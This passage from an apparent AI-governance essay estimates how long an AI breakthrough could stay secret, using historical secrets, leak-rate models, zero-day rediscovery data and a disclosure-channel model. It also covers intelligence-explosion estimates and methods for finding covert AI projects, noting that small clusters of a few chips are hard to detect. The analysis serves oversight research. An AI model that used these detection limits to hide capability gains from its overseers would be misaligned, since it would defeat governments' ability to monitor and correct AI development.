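A report about a new learning method is useful only if somebody who receives it can recognise a real breakthrough. A member of Congress, a state attorney general or an FBI field office would have trouble with this. CAISI has staff who could do it, but it sets standards and tests models rather than regulating anyone, so the proposed act might not protect an employee who reported directly to it. The employee would have to report to another agency instead and hope that it passed the report to CAISI. In Europe, the AI Office has technical staff and a panel of independent scientists, so it could judge a report better, but the law gives people less reason to send one.

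The number of tips would also be a problem. The SEC received about 25,000 in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees review the tips, or 500 to 830 each per year, which is roughly two to four every working day. An AI office would hear from cranks, disappointed investors and people who believed their chatbot was conscious. A reader with two hours for each message could not study an unfamiliar algorithm, but could check a solution to a problem that no public model can solve. If the office published a list of such problems, a genuine informant could stand out by submitting a solution, without revealing the method.

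## How long the secrets lasted and what that implies for AI

American scientists recognised the Soviet atomic test within three weeks, while the West took 16 years to learn how large the Soviet germ weapons programme was. Most of the other secrets lasted between three weeks and 16 years. Where outsiders don't know what a rival government knew, the table gives the date when anyone could have read about the discovery.

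| Discovery or programme | Date | First sign outside | Recognition at home | Recognition by a rival | Channel that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs only kilograms of uranium-235 (Britain) | Spring 1940 | Spy's report, September 1941 | Late summer 1941 | Soviet Union: partly in September 1942, fully in August 1945 | Spies, then Hiroshima |
| Soviet atomic test | 29 August 1949 | Radioactive dust, 3 September 1949 | At once | United States: 19 September 1949 | Air filters |
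| Public-key encryption (Britain) | January 1970 | Academic paper, November 1976 | Not before 1976 | Unknown; public from November 1976 | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis (United States) | By 1974 | Odd tables in DES, 1976 | Mid-1970s or earlier | Unknown; public from 1990 | Rediscovery |
| Biopreparat (Soviet Union) | 1973 | Anthrax deaths, April 1979 | At once | Britain: autumn 1989 | Defector |
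| OpenAI's reasoning models | By November 2023 | Press leak, November 2023 | Summer 2024 | Unknown; public from September 2024 | Voluntary disclosure |
| DeepSeek's GRPO | By February 2024 | Paper, February 2024 | January 2025, perhaps earlier | United States: January 2025 | Release of a working model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | Press leak, 26 March 2026 | By 29 March 2026 | Unknown; public from 7 April 2026 | Voluntary disclosure |
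| Weaknesses in current encryption | Not public | American warning, 2 December 2026 | Summer 2026 or later | Unknown; public from 2 December 2026 | Voluntary disclosure |

Reporting laws and whistleblowers do not appear because there is no public record of a government first learning of a new AI method through either. The thefts from OpenAI and Google are also left out because no public evidence shows that a foreign state received the stolen material.

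Some of the longest delays, ten years for Biopreparat and eleven months for GRPO, came after the first sign. Fallout from the Soviet test convinced the US Air Force in only 16 days.

### Secrets that nobody has exposed

The table can include only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, draws on the philosopher David Coady to make the same point about conspiracies in general. Historians can count only the exposed conspiracies, so nobody knows what share of all conspiracies fail.

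The gap distorts recent cases the most. Suppose that AI companies' secrets last ten years on average and are equally likely to come out at any time. Three years after a batch of secrets began, an observer would know of only 26% of them, and those would have lasted 1.4 years on average. The observer might take that as the average for all AI secrets, when the true figure is seven times as long. All the AI cases in the table date from the past three years or so, so their short lives are weak evidence that AI secrets come out quickly.

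There is also a bias in the other direction, toward long-kept secrets. Researchers publish most of their ideas within months, and hardly anyone writes about secrets that lasted only a couple of weeks.

Hagen also borrows Coady's point that a secret plot can succeed even if it comes out after the plotters have what they want. Someone who discovers an AI breakthrough might need to keep it secret for only the two years that Byrnes allows.

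### What exposed conspiracies suggest about leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure how fast people give secrets away. His formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

L is the chance that a secret comes out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of revealing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

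| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At these rates, a secret that 20 people know has a 0.016% to 0.97% chance of coming out within two years. If each person instead had a 2% chance of talking each year, the invented figure used earlier for AI staff, the odds would be roughly even.

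Critics soon found faults. In a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the formula fails for groups whose size changes. Grimes's curves for shrinking groups fell after a while, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time:

L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(t)dt), where φ(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁽ᵗ⁾

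The results for groups of constant size did not change. Another commenter objected that nobody could infer a general leak rate from three cases when one rate was more than 50 times the other two. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

Hagen's most damaging objection is that Grimes counted too many people. Grimes used the whole staff of the NSA, though far fewer people could have known about PRISM. He did this deliberately, to make p as low as possible and so favour the conspirators, but his figures are therefore a poor guide to a small group whose members all know the secret. At the FBI he counted 500 people, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Replacing 500 with 28 raises the chance of a leak among 20 people over two years from 1% to 15%.

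Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the people who exposed the three secrets had taken part in them. Hagen answers that they did at least work for the institutions involved. A start-up with five staff has no employees who are uninvolved in its secret. A leak also does not always end a secret. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's laboratory, first wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them.

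Grimes accepts that his leak rates may be too high because he used only exposed conspiracies, while the large headcounts make them too low. Nobody knows which error is bigger, so for a group of 20 his figures give little more than a range, from almost no chance of a leak to perhaps one in seven.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross argues that people's tendency to talk is not enough to rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. A team of five AI researchers fits this description until it wants to expand. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applies the corrected formula to growing groups. At the invented 2% rate, a team that grew steadily from five people to 100 over two years would have an 88% chance of a leak in that time, compared with 18% if it stayed at five.

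### How long software flaws stay secret

Hackers' records provide better data on rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) covers more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are software flaws with no publicly released fix. A private research group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. Because the data include these flaws, the results largely avoid the problem of missing secrets.

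Exploits and the flaws they used stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. If secrets were exposed at a constant rate of 0.145 per year, the average would be the same, with a quarter exposed within two years and a quarter still secret after 9.6. The constant rate fits the long-lived secrets well but predicts too few early exposures.

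Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, less than 1% in 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years.

Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the study measures how often flaws become public, whereas a government worries more about a rival that finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Clary adds that the study leaves out theft, although thieves had recently taken hacking tools from American intelligence agencies.

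Other researchers found higher rates. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that separate groups had independently discovered 12.7% of them. The figure ranged from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for its Android phone software. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* describes the same team's analysis of 4,300 flaws, which put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. Altogether, these studies suggest a yearly rate of roughly 0.06 to 0.22.

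The two cryptographic secrets lasted seven and 16 years, which correspond to rates of about 0.15 and 0.06, both within this range. But in fission research, several groups knew what to measure next, and rivals matched results within days or months.

A new learning method could be easier to rediscover than a particular software flaw, because a different method that worked equally well would alarm governments just as much. AI systems are also speeding up the search for flaws, and may do the same for learning methods. But if Byrnes is right that only a few enthusiasts will be working on the approach, the old rediscovery rates for flaws may be about right.

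### A model of the delay

These rates can go into a simple model with four channels: leaks, espionage, rediscovery and voluntary disclosure. Each has a constant yearly rate λ, and a rate of 0.5 means one event every two years on average. If the channels are independent, the chance that the secret survives for t years is:

S(t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄) × t)

In an invented example, the rates are 0.2 for leaks, 0.1 for espionage, 0.5 for rediscovery and 0.7 for voluntary disclosure. If the discoverer chooses to stay silent, the rate for voluntary disclosure falls to zero.

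| | Total yearly rate | Still secret after one year | Still secret after two years | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure possible | 1.5 | 22% | 5% | 8 months |
| Silence | 0.8 | 45% | 20% | 15 months |

Each channel's chance of being the first to work equals its share of the total. When disclosure is possible, it works first 47% of the time, while espionage works first only 7% of the time.

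Suppose that leaks and rediscoveries become public, spies inform only the rival government, and the discoverer informs only its home government. The home government then hears about the breakthrough at a rate of 1.4 a year and the rival at 0.8. If the discoverer stays silent, the home government's rate falls to 0.7, and the rival becomes slightly more likely to hear first.

A second discoverer may also keep quiet. Soviet physicists calculated a critical mass by 1941 without the British finding out. If half of all rediscoverers stayed silent, the total rate for a silent discoverer would fall from 0.8 to 0.55, and the secret would have a 58% chance of lasting a year.

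The measured rates are less encouraging than the invented ones. If Herr and colleagues' figure of 12.7% is treated as yearly, it gives a rediscovery rate of about 0.14. Grimes's highest estimate for 20 people gives a leak rate of only 0.005. With the same guess of 0.1 for espionage, the total for a silent discoverer is about 0.25 a year, so the secret has a 78% chance of lasting one year and 61% of lasting two. These figures seem more accurate for an obscure group, and the invented ones for a famous company in a crowded field.

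The model so far covers only the time until somebody outside has the information. Officials then need time to understand and believe it. If that takes a fixed r years, the chance that they are still unaware after t years is S(t − r).

| Chance that officials are still unaware | Immediate recognition | Six months to recognise | One year to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure possible, after one year | 22% | 47% | 100% |
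| Disclosure possible, after two years | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Silence, after one year | 45% | 67% | 100% |
| Silence, after two years | 20% | 30% | 45% |

Recognition could realistically take a year in a bad case, since Moscow took about that long to act on the MAUD report. But the time depends on the channel. A demonstration might convince officials within weeks, whereas a spy's account could take months to check. Silence therefore removes the channel that would probably convince officials fastest, which is also the one with the highest rate.

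### Correlated channels and changing rates

The four channels are unlikely to be independent. A famous company faces more leaks, more spying and more rivals than an obscure team does.

Suppose half of all discoverers are famous, with a total rate of 2.7, and half are obscure, with a rate of 0.3. The average is still 1.5, but 40% of the secrets survive one year, compared with 22% if every discoverer had the same rate, and 28% survive two years, compared with 5%. About 92% of the secrets that last a year belong to obscure groups. Only about a third of the survivors come out in the following year, compared with 78% if the rates were equal.

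The data on software flaws are consistent with such a mixture. Ablon and Bogart found that when other people discovered the same flaw, they often did so within the first year. In Herr and colleagues' data for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. A secret that survives the early period, when others are working on the same thing, may last much longer.

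One event can also cause another. A briefing to the home government can lead to leaks and spying, and a public announcement can speed up rediscovery, as OpenAI's release of o1-preview may have done.

When a project hides from its own government, it can become easier for another government to penetrate. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, put avoiding political oversight ahead of preventing espionage. An AI company could likewise put keeping its work from Congress ahead of protecting it from spies.

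Rates may also rise over time, because there would be little worth leaking, stealing or reporting during the toy stage that Byrnes expects. Suppose the total rate were 0.2 in the first year and 2.8 in the second, which again averages 1.5. The chance of secrecy after two years would still be 5%, but after one year it would be 82% instead of 22%. Governments would then usually learn of the breakthrough only after it had begun to work well.

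### How far AI could advance during the delay

Even a few months' delay could matter if AI systems began to improve themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research. The outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast AI researchers improve AI with how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. This r is not the recognition time above. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

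Existing estimates of r for three areas of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

As a rough estimate, if the pace of progress grew by the same proportion every month until it reached ten times today's, a government that learned of the change after six months would have missed about nine months of progress at today's pace. After a year it would have missed 2.4 years' worth, and after 18 months almost six. In the model with invented rates and immediate recognition, a silent discoverer's secret has a 30% chance of lasting 18 months. With the measured rates, the chance is 69%.

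Chan and colleagues stress that several things could slow this down. Large training runs can take three months or more, some research tasks may resist automation, and new training data may run short. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. An explosion requires AI to become capable of more research tasks and to need less compute for those it can already do, and both have to happen fast enough. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. A breakthrough that needs little compute would greatly increase efficiency, but a single jump would not be enough if progress then returned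 to its old pace.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a software explosion starting from GPT-6 could make AI up to 100,000 times more efficient, though diminishing returns might stop it sooner. A gain of that size would cut the compute needed for a training run as large as Grok 4's to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a small company could afford. A software explosion inside a large company could therefore produce methods that small groups could use in secret.

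A small group that made the breakthrough would start with far fewer AI researchers than a large developer. Chan and colleagues calculate that one large developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Ten H100s might run a few dozen human-level AIs, based on Byrnes's estimate that each needs one gaming card. The group could rent more chips, but it would need money and might attract attention. This shortage of AI researchers is the best reason to think that a small group would progress more slowly than the tenfold figure suggests, unless its method improved very quickly with little computing.

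At large companies, a government could watch for faster AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient. A sudden rise in either would alert officials even if nobody had told them about a new method. Without such reports, the automation of AI research could go far before outsiders noticed, because companies use the relevant systems internally first.

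### Searches for covert AI projects

Most published work on finding secret AI projects assumes large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers facilities with as much computing power as 100 to 100,000 H100s. It concludes that hiding the largest would be difficult but not impossible, and that smaller ones are harder to find. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, investigators can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave around a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster.

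*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks at power use. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, though a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply that without the public grid. Only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so inspectors could list them. Ten H100s would draw roughly a thousandth as much power as the smallest of these.

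*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections, infrared satellite images and records from suppliers of data centre parts. These methods also work best on large sites, but according to the paper, developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller clusters.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to take control of nearly all AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and sales records would reveal others. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for 30,000 groups to have ten each.

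A median estimate in the discussion beneath *Additional research for Plan A* is that a secret project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of discovery. One commenter objected, much as Byrnes might, that a human brain needs only about as much processing as one H100 provides, so a far smaller project could still be dangerous.

All these figures concern how much a project could hide, and none is an estimate of how many months it would take to find a group with ten chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals more directly with small projects and is less optimistic, concluding that covert AI research, which needs relatively few chips, looks harder to detect than past secret programmes.

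According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating, but this record leaves out any violations that inspectors never found. An earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on facilities that countries had declared, and it missed major violations. A government that watched only registered data centres could make the same mistake.

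For small projects, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests anonymous channels for whistleblowers, better lie detectors, and undercover agents who offer researchers jobs on illegal projects or try to rent chips from their owners. The undercover operations would need a law that banned the research.
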